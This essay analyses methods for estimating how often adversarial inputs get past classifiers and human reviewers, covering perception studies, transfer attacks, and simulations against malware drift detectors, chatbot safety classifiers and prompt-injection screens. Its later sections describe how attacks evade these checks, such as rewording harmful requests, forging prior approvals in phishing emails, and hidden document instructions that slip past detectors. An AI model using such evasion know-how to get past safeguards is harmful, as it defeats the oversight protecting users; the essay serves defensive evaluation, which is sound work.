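Step 5 suits an uploader who can't test drafts on the reviewer and so judges how noticeable a perturbation is by its size. An uploader who could test drafts would search directly for images the reviewer accepts. Klemenc and Trittenbach call the smallest perturbation the worst case for the operator, but this is true only if larger perturbations are always at least as noticeable.

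Within one kind of noise, size is a reasonable guide to whether people will notice it. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a way to add protective noise to portraits. Volunteers who saw an original beside its altered copy did no better than chance at picking out the altered one when the noise size was 4/255, but identified it 88.3% of the time at 16/255.

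The size of a change is a poor guide to how noticeable it is when the changes differ in kind. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) let people strengthen an alteration to a photograph until they could just notice it, and analysed the answers of the 42 participants who passed attention checks. One alteration changed the red value at 288 random places in a picture of a cat, and another changed it at 288 places around the cat's eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps out of 255 and the change around the eyes at 37. Suppose an uploader can get past the filter with either 40 steps around the eyes or 50 steps at scattered places. The rule selects the first because it is smaller, but more than half of the participants would have noticed it, and fewer than half would have noticed the second.

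The same thing could happen with the fourth image in the example. Its smallest successful perturbation was 8/255, and the reviewer noticed it. If one of the attacks had also produced one of 10/255 that the reviewer would have missed, the simulation would still submit the smaller one and report 3/5. An uploader with a better sense of what people notice would submit the larger one and achieve 4/5.

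The difference between size and visibility can be extreme. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which people can hardly see but which changes many pixel values by a lot. The reviewer doesn't have the original for comparison, so a slightly rotated picture gives little reason for suspicion. (Sen and colleagues' participants could go back to the original, which made the changes easier to spot.)

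In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants marked 84% of one attack's images as altered and about 30% of another's, although both attacks had the same perturbation limit of 16/255. All 40 images were altered, and participants had to mark exactly 20 of them. The results therefore rank the attacks by visibility but don't show how often a reviewer would flag each one.

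An adversary can also try to make an attack hard to see without consulting the reviewer. *IAP* (2025) presents an attack that chooses the position and content of a small patch so that it blends in. Participants identified 4.2% of these patches, compared with 94.5% of those from another patch attack.

The algorithm accepts any distance, so the operator can choose one closer to human vision. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between people's judgments and a distance computed from a neural network's internal responses to two images. Sen and colleagues tested a similar measure and rejected it, along with every pixel-based distance they tried. These findings can both be right, because a measure may track visibility well overall and still put two versions of the same image in the wrong order. Step 5 depends on that order.

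The rule also means that adding an attack to the set can lower the estimate. Suppose a new attack finds a change of 3/255 for the third image, concentrated on a face. The simulation now submits this instead of the change of 4/255. If the reviewer notices it, the estimate falls from 3/5 to 2/5, even though the adversary has gained an option.

### What the adversary can see

The adversary's access to the filter determines which attacks belong in the set:

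| Access | How the search works | Feedback from the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Calculate which pixel changes lower the filter's score fastest | Unlimited, on a private copy |
| Scores | Try changes and keep those that lower the score | A score for each query |
| Labels only | Start from an image that passes and move it towards the copyrighted one | "Passed" or "blocked" for each upload |
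| Substitute model | Attack a different model and submit the result | None before submission |

An attacker with access to the detector's gradients can also run attacks that don't need them, so the operator should include those attacks too. Siedel and colleagues compared a gradient attack with HopSkipJump, which needs only the classifier's output. The gradient attack found smaller perturbations on average and took less time per step, but HopSkipJump did better on some of the 20 images.

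An uploader who sees only labels has to upload an image for every query. If the platform would suspend the account after 50 blocked uploads, that uploader cannot run an attack that needs 10,000 queries per image. The operator therefore has to limit the number of queries in the simulated attack as well as the type of access.

Step 4 has to change if the uploader uses a substitute model. The algorithm discards versions that the real filter blocks, but this uploader doesn't learn whether a version is blocked until after submitting it. The operator should select a version using only the substitute and then test it once on the real filter. Otherwise the simulated uploader gets information that is unavailable under the threat model.

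Submitting the smallest perturbation that fools the substitute also makes less sense here, because it may not fool the filter. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) prepares attacks on CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, and uses them against other image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 71.1% of the time with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 96.3% with a limit of 32/255. Volunteers rated nearly all the altered images as normal at the lower limit, but 32.7% as abnormal at the higher one. An uploader with a single try has to weigh the risk that the attack fails against the risk that someone notices the alteration, and the best perturbation size may be well above the minimum.

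### Choosing substitute models

The success of a transfer attack depends on the substitute. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, transferred attacks among 20 image networks. Attacks prepared on small, simple networks generally transferred best. Large, complex networks were the easiest targets, and the average success rate ranged from 68% against SqueezeNet, a small network, to 87% against the largest version of RegNet.

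The absolute success rates need some caution. Several attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time after transfer, while attacks on the network they were built for averaged 87%. It would be surprising for an attack to work better on a model it wasn't designed for. The counts may include images that the networks would have misclassified without an attack.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes a procedure for testing a model against transferred attacks before release. Cox and Bunzel claim that full coverage is infeasible. Earlier research found that the inputs that fool a model fill large connected regions, and that the regions of different models overlap. A complete test would have to find every overlap between the tested model's region and that of any substitute an adversary might use. Cox and Bunzel add that even a simple problem in robust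 optimisation is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves all large cases quickly. This is only an analogy, since one problem's worst-case difficulty doesn't show how hard it is to test a particular filter. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because nobody can list every model that an adversary might train.

Cox and Bunzel recommend choosing substitutes by their similarity to the tested model, measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how two networks respond internally to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. They advise using more than two substitutes, preferably five or more, with at least one scoring high (about 0.55 or above) and at least one scoring low (about 0.35 or below). A similar substitute probably shares many of the tested model's weaknesses, so a second similar one might mostly repeat the first test, while a dissimilar one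 may reveal other weaknesses. The tester then uses regression to estimate the risk from the results. Cox and Bunzel report no experiments with this procedure.

The suggested thresholds may be hard to meet. They come from Klause and Bunzel's 20 networks, whose similarity scores averaged 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both thresholds are two standard deviations from the average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, only four or five of the 190 pairs would meet each threshold, and at least half of the networks would have no partner that is similar enough. Cox and Bunzel say that testers should adjust the thresholds by experiment.

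A more serious problem is the weak evidence that similarity predicts transfer. Klause and Bunzel found no consistent correlation between the two across networks and attacks. The network most similar to SqueezeNet, for example, had one of the lowest transfer rates with it. Their decision tree predicted the success rate to within one percentage point in 96% of test cases for targeted black-box attacks, but in only 3% for targeted white-box attacks. The 96% result may have little to do with similarity, because the tree also received the number of layers in each network. If the pairs were split at random, most networks would appear in both the training and the test data, so the tree could have identified a network by its layer count and predicted its usual rate.

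Even if similarity did predict transfer, a deliberately varied set of substitutes would not represent the ones that adversaries use. Suppose attacks prepared on one substitute get 60% of images past the filter, and attacks prepared on another get 20% past. The average, 40%, is right for an uploader who is equally likely to use either. An uploader who knows which is better succeeds with 60% of images, and one who can submit both versions of every image succeeds with between 60% and 80%. Varied substitutes help find weaknesses, but to estimate a success rate, the operator should start with the models an uploader would most likely download, such as CLIP.

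### What "unbiased" means

Klemenc and Trittenbach show that their estimate is unbiased. If the operator drew many random samples of images and repeated the simulation on each, the results would on average equal the true undetected success rate. That rate applies only to the attack strategy, filter and reviewer in the simulation, and to the population the images came from.

A single result can still be far off. If the true rate is 50%, a sample of five images gives an estimate of 20% or less about 19% of the time. The estimate is also consistent, meaning it approaches the true rate as the sample grows.

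Some measures of robustness lack these properties. Some evaluations report the size of the perturbations instead, and one could summarise a classifier by the smallest successful perturbation in the whole sample, which is 1/255 in the five-image example. Adding images can lower this number but never raise it, so it depends on how many images the operator tests. In Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiments, it approached zero for all four classifiers, and the safest classifier by this measure was different from the safest by their own estimate.

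The guarantee also requires the operator to fix the strategy before looking at the results. An operator who tries ten attack settings on the same 200 images and reports the highest success rate will tend to overstate the rate for that setting, because it came out highest partly by luck. Running the chosen setting on fresh images removes this bias.

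## Estimating whether an attack is noticed

Human review is the slowest part of the simulation. If an operator compares four classifiers on 200 images each, up to 800 altered images can get past them, and inspecting all 800 at 30 seconds each would take nearly seven hours. The operator can't reuse the verdicts for another classifier, because the attacks tailor each altered image to the classifier they target.

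Klemenc and Trittenbach propose studying the reviewer once. The operator shows the reviewer a modest number of altered images, records the size of each perturbation and whether the reviewer noticed it, and fits a curve that gives the chance of a miss at each perturbation size. Later simulations use this curve. A platform would need separate curves for a filter that blocks copyrighted portraits and a filter that blocks violent pictures, but it could use the same portrait curve for every version of the portrait filter.

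### The miss probability function

The curve is the miss probability function:

m(s) = P(reviewer misses the alteration, given that the smallest successful perturbation has size s)

A reviewer may notice a change of 4/255 in one image and miss one of the same size in another, so no function of size can predict every verdict. Klemenc and Trittenbach therefore require only that the function be right on average over the successful attacks.

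The simulation supplies the distribution of the smallest successful sizes:

F(s) = P(the attack succeeds with a perturbation of size s or less)

An image on which every attack fails has an infinite size, so F levels off at the attack success rate and not at 1. The undetected success rate is the average of m over this distribution:

undetected success rate = ∫ m(s) dF(s)

With *n* simulated images, the operator estimates the integral with a sum over the images on which the attack succeeded:

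estimate = (1/n) × Σ m(sᵢ)

Here is the calculation for the five-image example, with assumed miss probabilities:

| Image | Smallest successful perturbation | F at that size | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/255 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2/255 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 4/255 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8/255 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | None found | – | Adds 0 to the sum |

The miss probabilities add up to 2.55, so the estimate is 2.55/5 = 0.51. The reviewer who looked at these images missed the first three and noticed the fourth, which gave 3/5. The two results are compatible, because a reviewer with these miss probabilities would give exactly those four verdicts 46% of the time, and the result would average 0.51 over many repeated reviews. Using probabilities instead of single verdicts removes the chance variation in the verdicts, provided the probabilities are right.

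Benchmarks usually set a hard size limit instead and count only the successful attacks whose perturbations fall within it. This amounts to assuming that a reviewer misses every perturbation up to the limit and notices every larger one. In the example, raising the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 doubles the result from 0.4 to 0.8, even though the tester picks the limit by convention.

Any falling curve is equivalent to a weighted mixture of hard limits. The curve in the example drops by 0.05 between the first and second sizes, by 0.3 between the second and third, and by 0.5 between the third and fourth, with 0.1 left over. Weighting the success rates by these drops gives the same estimate:

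0.05 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.51

If attacks succeed less often against classifier A than against classifier B at every size limit, then A has the lower undetected success rate for any reviewer who misses large changes less often than small ones. The operator needs to know how often the reviewer misses changes of each size only if A does better at some limits and B at others, or to find out how large the difference in undetected success rate is.

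Klemenc and Trittenbach call m the "detection probability function", although in their formula it is the probability that the reviewer does *not* detect the change. Someone who took the name literally would enter 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 in the example and get 0.29, the share of images that fool the filter but get caught by the reviewer. Klemenc and Trittenbach also suggest restricting the function to "monotonic non-decreasing" curves, but a miss probability should fall as the perturbation grows. A program that has to fit a non-decreasing curve to steadily falling answers returns a flat line, so the size of the perturbation no longer makes any difference.

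### Fitting the curve

In an appendix, Klemenc and Trittenbach sketch how to fit the function by logistic regression, using 30 samples. A logistic curve for this purpose has the form

m(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(s − c)))

where *c* is the size at which the reviewer misses half of the alterations and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. With sizes in steps of 1/255, *c* = 4.8 and *b* = 0.7, the miss probabilities for the four successful attacks are 0.93, 0.88, 0.64 and 0.10. These are close to the assumed values, and the estimate is again 0.51.

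Thirty answers leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose this curve is the true one and the operator spreads 30 images about evenly over the four sizes. Error in the fitted curve gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.05, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.41 to 0.61. Simulating more attacks, even 10,000 images in the same proportions, does not reduce this standard error. Halving it takes about 120 answers from the reviewer.

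The proof that the estimator is unbiased assumes that the miss probability function is correct, so it does not cover this error. If the fitted curve is too high at the sizes where most attacks succeed, the estimate will also be too high, and a larger sample will not remove the bias. Comparisons between classifiers are less affected, since a curve that is too high everywhere raises all their estimates.

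The curve also depends on which images the reviewer sees. By definition, m(s) covers the images an adversary would submit, which are the smallest successful alterations, but the sketch plots a point for every output of the attacks. This yields more data but can distort the curve. An image that gets past the filter at 2/255 would also appear in an 8/255 version, which no uploader in this threat model would submit. If images that easily get past the filter also hide noise well, the curve will be too high at 8/255.

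### Perturbation size and human perception

For a single classifier, the estimate can be correct even if the size of a change doesn't predict its visibility. Suppose the reviewer misses 60% of the submitted images, however large the change. The correct curve is then flat at 0.6, and the estimate is correctly 0.6 times the attack success rate. By the law of total probability, the estimate is correct for any measure of size, as long as the curve describes the same classifier and attacks as the simulation. Size has to predict visibility when the operator uses the curve for a different classifier or attack, and the curve was fitted to avoid a new review for each classifier.

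Several experiments have measured how often people notice adversarial changes of a given size. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, participants saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then either the same photograph or an altered copy. They called the images different in 7% of altered pairs when changes were limited to 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so more than half of the 7% may be false alarms.

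Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people 50 pictures of birds each, one at a time, and asked whether each picture contained an adversarial change. Participants missed most changes at 1/255 and 2/255, but noticed most at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

A third experiment, in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, went up to 16/255. Participants labelled 25 altered and 25 unaltered images. The results for all three are:

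| Experiment | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* | Say whether two successive images differ | 11% | 39% | – |
| Redgrave and Czajka | Say whether a single image is altered | Over 50% | Over 80% | – |
| *Pushing the Frontier* | Say whether a single image is altered | – | 27% | 42% |

Within each experiment, people noticed larger changes more often, which supports the assumption of a falling curve. But the height of the curve varies widely between experiments. At 8/255, people noticed from 27% to over 80% of the changes. Applied to the five-image example, the rates from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* give (0.95 + 0.93 + 0.89 + 0.61)/5 = 0.68, keeping the assumed 0.95 for the smallest change. Redgrave and Czajka's participants missed fewer than half of the changes at 4/255 and fewer than a fifth at 8/255. Even with the assumed values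 of 0.95 and 0.9 for the two smallest changes, their rates give less than 0.51.

The tasks probably account for some of the difference. Redgrave and Czajka showed participants examples of altered images beforehand, and four out of five pictures in the survey were altered. Each participant saw the original and all four altered versions of the same photograph, so they could learn what to look for. A reviewer on an upload platform sees an image once, without the original, among thousands that nobody has tampered with. All of these experiments asked people to look for differences or alterations, so they may overstate how much a busy reviewer would notice. But a trained reviewer who can zoom in may do better than a volunteer who sees the image for one second. An operator who uses a published curve has little idea how wrong it is, and should test the platform's own reviewers under their normal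 working conditions.

This would mean slipping altered images into the ordinary review queue. Reviewers also flag some harmless images, so the miss probability for a change of size zero is one minus their false alarm rate. In the *Pushing the Frontier* experiment, participants flagged 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 but also 6.9% of the unaltered ones. The operator should not subtract these false alarms when estimating the undetected success rate, because an uploader fails whenever a reviewer flags the image, whatever the reason.

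Whether people notice a change depends on the area it covers as well as its size. On Sen and colleagues' cat picture, the median participant noticed a change to a central 8-by-12-pixel patch at 35 steps out of 255, and a change to a central 101-by-101-pixel square at 12 steps. A 20-step change to either area has the same size by the usual measure, but most participants would notice it in the larger area and miss it in the smaller one.

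Counting the altered pixels is not a reliable way to estimate whether people will notice a change. On a picture of a panda, the median participant noticed a change to the central square at 6 steps, but a change to every pixel only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur. Of the measures they compared, the one that best matched people's answers was calculated by cubing the change to each pixel value, adding up the cubes and taking the cube root. Even this measure gave considerably different values for changes that people found equally noticeable.

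Some large changes are hard to spot. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that alter an image's colours or texture with no limit on the pixel values. Participants saw an altered image beside the original for three seconds and then chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered version 47.6% of the time for one attack and 43.3% for the other, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. A curve fitted to pixel noise would give such images a miss probability near zero. (Looking realistic is not quite the same as looking untouched, but a reviewer without the original can only judge the former.)

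The operator could fit the curve to a different distance, since the formulas work with any. An obvious candidate is LPIPS, a neural-network distance that closely tracked people's judgments in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. In *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, images altered with a pixel limit of 8/255 had an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 from the originals, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Some images therefore changed far more than others under the same pixel limit. *RAID* does not describe its changes as imperceptible at any limit, because a low LPIPS distance doesn't establish that people can't see a change.

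*R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13/255, can produce a large LPIPS distance between two images that show the same thing, so an operator who switches to LPIPS should still check the curve against real reviewers. The simulated adversary must also use LPIPS when choosing which alteration to submit, or the curve will describe different images from those in the simulation.

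### One curve for several classifiers

Klemenc and Trittenbach assume that, with a suitable distance, a reviewer is equally likely to miss attacks of a given size whichever classifier they target. This can be false even when two classifiers need perturbations of the same size. Suppose every successful attack on classifiers A and B has size 4/255, but attacks on A spread the change over the background while attacks on B concentrate it on faces. If the reviewer misses 80% of the attacks on A and 20% of those on B, a curve fitted to A's images overstates the rate of undetected successful attacks on B by a factor of four.

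There is evidence that a perturbation's effect on what people see depends on the network it was calculated on. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) calculated perturbations on an ordinary network and on networks trained to resist attacks. They showed people each altered image for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it showed. Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected the answers. With equally large perturbations from one of the robust networks, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal.

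Those perturbations were large, typically changing each pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255, and the experiment measured what people thought they saw, not whether they suspected tampering. A reviewer might accept an image of a cat that had been altered to look convincingly like a dog. So although the result shows that equally large perturbations can look very different to people depending on how developers trained the classifier, it doesn't show whether a curve fitted to an ordinary classifier would be too high or too low for a robust one. This is a problem because operators would often want to use the method to decide whether robust training is worthwhile.

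Attacks on robust classifiers also need larger perturbations. In Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiment, changes of up to 2/255 were enough to fool an ordinary classifier on 70% of images, but the three robust ones on only 13% to 20%. A curve fitted to images from attacks on the ordinary classifier would therefore be based on few answers at the larger sizes that matter most for the robust ones.

An operator can test the assumption on a small sample. For each new classifier, the reviewer looks at, say, 50 randomly chosen images that got past it, and the operator compares the number the reviewer misses with the number the curve predicts. If the curve predicts 30 misses and the reviewer misses 15, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the classifier needs its own curve. This brings back some human review, but much less than inspecting every image.

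### Ranking classifiers without a reviewer

For academic benchmarks, which rarely have a reviewer, Klemenc and Trittenbach propose a substitute for the fitted curve. They tested it on CIFAR-10 by comparing four published classifiers on the same 200 images, with 24 attack settings. One classifier, Baseline, had no special protection, and the other three used different forms of robustness training.

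The substitute assumes that a reviewer is about as sensitive to perturbations as the classifiers are on average:

m(s) = 1 − (average of F(s) over the classifiers in the comparison)

If changes of up to 4/255 fool the four classifiers on 40% of images on average, the imaginary reviewer notices 40% of changes of size 4/255 and misses 60%. Klemenc and Trittenbach offer no evidence that real reviewers behave like this, and intend the scores only for comparing classifiers with each other. The results were:

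| Classifier | Score | Attack success rate up to 2/255 | Attack success rate up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.76 | 70% | 100% |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 16% | 48% |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 20% | 42% |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 13% | 33% |

Carmon-Semi had the lowest attack success rate at every size, so it would rank first with any falling curve. The only assumption this requires about the reviewer is that the same curve applies to all four classifiers.

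The order of the middle two classifiers, Engstrom-Robust and Rice-Overfit, depends on the reviewer. Engstrom-Robust is safer if reviewers notice everything above 2/255, and Rice-Overfit is safer if they miss everything up to 8/255. Suppose a reviewer misses every change up to 2/255, a fixed share of those between 2/255 and 8/255, and none above 8/255. If that share is 40%, the two classifiers tie, each with an undetected success rate of 28.8%. Participants in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* missed well over 40% of changes in this range, which favours Rice-Overfit. Redgrave and Czajka's participants missed fewer than 20% at the upper end of the range, which could favour Engstrom-Robust. Klemenc and Trittenbach place Rice-Overfit ahead by 0.01, but this lead depends as much on the reviewer they assumed as on the classifiers.

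The scores look like probabilities of damage, but they aren't. Four classifiers and 200 images make 800 pairs, each with its own smallest successful perturbation. Under the substitute curve, the miss probability for a pair is the share of the 800 pairs that need a larger perturbation. Suppose that every attack eventually succeeds and no two sizes are equal. The pair with the smallest perturbation then gets 799/800, the next one 798/800, and so on down to 0 for the largest. The average over all pairs, which is also the average of the four scores, is

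(0 + 1 + … + 799) / 800² = ½ × (1 − 1/800) ≈ 0.499

This calculation does not use the perturbation sizes. If fooling each of the four classifiers took perturbations ten times as large, every score would stay the same, although a human reviewer would catch far more of the attacks. The four published scores average 0.49.

Attacks that never succeed lower the average only slowly. If no attack works on a share *u* of the pairs, the average is about (1 − u²)/2. With *u* = 10% it is 0.495, and even with *u* = 50% it is 0.375. Carmon-Semi's score of 0.33 means that, for a random image attacked on Carmon-Semi and a random pair from the pool, there is a 33% chance that the attack on Carmon-Semi succeeds with the smaller perturbation. It therefore doesn't mean that a third of attacks would get through unnoticed.

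Statisticians call such a quantity a relative effect. *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks* (Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues, 2018) shows that the order of relative effects can depend on how much each group contributes to the pool. Its example uses three dice, each of which beats one of the others with probability 7/12 and loses to the third with the same probability. All three have a relative effect of 0.5 when they contribute equally to the pool, but when one die contributes two thirds of the observations, the effects differ and their order depends on which die it is.

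In Klemenc and Trittenbach's method every classifier contributes equally, but adding a classifier changes the pool and can have the same result. Here is an example with five images per classifier and sizes in steps of 1/255:

| Classifier | Smallest successful perturbations | Score among A and B | Score among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B | 1.1, 1.2, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
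| C | 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5 | – | 0.67 |

Adding classifier C to the comparison makes A look safer than B, when B had looked safer before, although neither A nor B has changed. C is vulnerable to perturbations of between 2 and 3 steps, and including it makes the simulated reviewer more likely to notice anything larger. This favours A, because the perturbations that fool it are all just above 3 steps. Testing another classifier would not make real reviewers more observant.

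Benchmark designers could avoid such reversals by choosing one falling curve in advance, perhaps from a perception experiment, and using it for every classifier. Each classifier's score would then no longer depend on its competitors, though it still wouldn't be the probability of damage on any particular platform. If they also published the full distribution of perturbation sizes for each classifier, an operator could combine it with a curve for the platform's own reviewers.

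## What simulations have measured for malware, media and prompt detectors

When the detector is a program, the operator doesn't need a miss probability function, because the simulation can run the program on every altered input. Several 2026 simulations do something like this for the kinds of systems companies use. Yang and colleagues attacked malware classifiers backed by a check for unusual files, and *Confidently Wrong* covers programs that screen text for prompt injection. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks on safety classifiers, which decide whether a chatbot should receive a message. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) covers detectors of AI-generated images, and *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) covers detectors of deepfakes. These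 two media studies include no second check, so they measure only the attack success rate.

| Study | What the adversary has | Inputs attacked | Second check | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A tenth of the training data | 4,741 Windows and 4,542 Android malware samples | An analyst inspects the 500 most unusual files | Not given (fixed workload) |
| Li and colleagues | The questions the classifier answers | 100 harmful requests, 100 phishing emails | A reviewer sees verdicts with confidence below 0.7 | 27% for the main system, on requests |
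| *Confidently Wrong* | A fixed set of public attacks | 210 documents with hidden instructions | A screening program in front of a language model | 3% to 40% on documents |
| Budhkar and colleagues | Full access to the classifier | Images from one generator | None | Under 1%, judging by accuracy |
| Mamede and colleagues | Full access to a substitute | 2,000 deepfakes | None | Not given |

### A check by a different model

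The simulated malware author trains substitute models on the known data and computes a single alteration to apply to every malware file. The alteration may only raise the values of a file's features, because adding padding or extra function calls rarely breaks a program. In the Windows dataset, only 17 of the 2,381 features are safe to change. In the Android dataset, each feature indicates whether an app contains a particular component, and the attacker may add up to 500 components.

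Against the Android classifier alone, the attack succeeded 72.1% of the time with 50 added features, 74.3% with 100 and 98.3% with 200. Yang and colleagues show the undetected success rates in charts and describe in words whether they rose or fell. Against CADE, one of two drift detectors in the study, the undetected success rate fell for two of the three substitute models when the number of added features rose from 50 to 100, even though the attack success rate rose slightly. The undetected success rate could rise again at 200 features, when the attacker chose from the 1,000 most useful features instead of the best 200.

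For the Windows alterations that always fooled the classifier, the undetected success rate is simply the share of files that the drift detector overlooks.

The two drift detectors respond differently to heavy alterations. CADE learns where typical benign and typical malicious files lie, and treats a file as unusual if it is far from the centre of both groups, as heavily altered malware can be. Transcendent measures a file's distance from a decision boundary and treats files far from it as typical, so it can pass a file that CADE would send to the analyst. Attacks got past Transcendent much more often when it used the internal features of an ordinary classifier network than when it used those of a network trained to keep benign and malicious files far apart. A drift detector adds little protection if it tends to fail on the same files as the classifier.

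The attack success rate is also a poor guide to which attack the operator should worry about. Alterations computed on three substitute networks fooled the classifier at similar rates, within about 5 percentage points at every size limit. But as the alterations grew, those computed on a substitute classifier lost effectiveness fastest against CADE, though they could do better than the others against one version of Transcendent.

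The analyst's workload of 500 files can also affect the undetected success rate. Inspecting only the 200 most unusual files would raise the rate or leave it unchanged, because any file outside the top 500 is also outside the top 200. The analyst would then see 3% of the month's Windows files instead of 8%, and 5% of the Android files instead of 12%. Yang and colleagues tried 200 only in an experiment on poisoning, so there is no measured evasion rate for that workload.

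An attacker can also exceed a fixed inspection workload by submitting many files. If 2,000 altered files arrive in a month and all rank as the most unusual, the analyst still inspects only 500, and the other 1,500 escape inspection. The simulation also assumes that the analyst recognises all the malware among the inspected files. Suppose that every altered file fools the classifier and 40% escape inspection. If the analyst misses one in ten of the rest, the undetected success rate rises from 40% to 46%.

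### Checks that use the model's own confidence

A cheaper arrangement has no second model and sends only low-confidence verdicts to a person. Li and colleagues examined this arrangement for Jev, a commercial safety classifier from TypeSafe AI. Jev answers fixed questions about a message, such as whether it asks for help with a crime, and gives a probability for each answer. The vendor's recommended policy turns the answers into an action: pass, review, block, or refer the sender to support. Li and colleagues assumed that a reviewer also sees any verdict with a confidence below 0.7.

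Without any attack, Jev flagged 79 of 100 harmful requests. The most damaging attack that they put through the confidence check added a sentence recasting the request as a call for a general explanation. It had these effects on the 79:

| Result of the attack | Requests | Confidence still 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Action no milder than before | 60 | – |
| Block became review | 12 | 1 |
| Request passed | 7 | 0 |

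The attack success rate is 7/79, or 9%. The attack softened the verdict while confidence stayed at 0.7 or more in only 1 of the 79 requests, or 1.3%, which Li and colleagues call the gate-bypass rate. That request went to human review anyway, so the undetected success rate is 0/79, although with so few requests the true rate could be 3% or 4%. The attack got requests through by lowering Jev's confidence in its verdict, which is what the confidence rule checks.

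Jev achieved this result while flagging 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for five general language models that answered the same questions. Harmless requests that passed with low confidence would also go to a reviewer but are not included in the 27%, so the total workload could be considerably higher. A rule that sends most messages to a reviewer will catch most attacks.

Against the general language models, the same attack succeeded on 56% of the requests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had blocked and 54% of those blocked by GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues calculated the gate-bypass rate only for Jev, which computes its own confidence, while the general models only wrote a probability into their answers. These models' undetected success rates are therefore unknown, and a reviewer might have caught many of those requests or hardly any.

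Both of Jev's rates also leave out the 21 harmful requests that it passed before any attack. An operator estimating how much harmful material gets through has to add them back. The omission matters more for phishing emails. Jev recognised only 62 of 100 before any attack, though it raised no false alarms on 100 legitimate emails. The strongest attack, which added forged approvals from earlier checks, got 29% of the 62 through, or about 18 emails. With the 38 that Jev had already missed, 56 of the 100 phishing emails would get through, assuming the attack didn't lead Jev to catch any of those 38.

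There is no gate-bypass rate for phishing because the rule uses Jev's confidence in its answer about how severe the harm would be, and the phishing test doesn't include that question. The reassuring result of zero therefore comes from the task on which Jev resisted attacks better.

*Confidently Wrong* defines severity as one minus the attack probability that a detector assigns, averaged over the attacks it misses. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three prompt-injection detectors, in every test with enough misses to calculate it. The paper argues that sending uncertain cases to a person would not help, because the detectors assign an attack probability near zero to the attacks they miss.

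The severity figures are weak evidence for this. The author set each detector's alarm threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, which put the thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, so with a threshold of 0.004 its severity must be above 0.996. The author acknowledges this and adds that missed attacks typically scored well below the threshold. But a reviewer could still find them if harmless documents scored even lower.

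The ranking of the scores is therefore more informative. For hidden instructions that change the model's task, the three detectors scored a random attack above a random harmless document only 42% to 63% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Reviewing the highest-scoring documents would waste most of the reviewer's time, so the author's conclusion holds for these detectors, but not for a fourth detector in the study, a general language model prompted to screen for injections. Its severity was 1.00 and it missed 80.5% of the same attacks, but it scored the attack above the harmless document 91% of the time. A reviewer could catch many of the missed attacks by reading the highest-scoring documents below its threshold.

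### Whether a missed attack works

A hidden instruction that gets past the screen does no harm if the language model ignores it. *Confidently Wrong* therefore gave the 210 attacked documents to two small open models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and asked for summaries. For some attacks, a program checked whether the instruction had taken effect, for example by looking for text in the wrong language, and a separate language model judged the rest. *Confidently Wrong* also subtracted the rate at which the same behaviour occurred with clean documents.

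| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless documents flagged | Missed and worked, larger model | Missed and worked, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 68% | 40% | 26% | 29% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 56% | 15% | 25% | 23% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 95% | 3% | 40% | 42% |

Only 41% to 43% of the hidden instructions worked on either model, so the miss rates alone would overstate the undetected success rate more than twofold. Of the attacks that worked, the first two detectors in the table missed 53% to 68%, and the smaller version of Prompt-Guard-2 missed nearly all.

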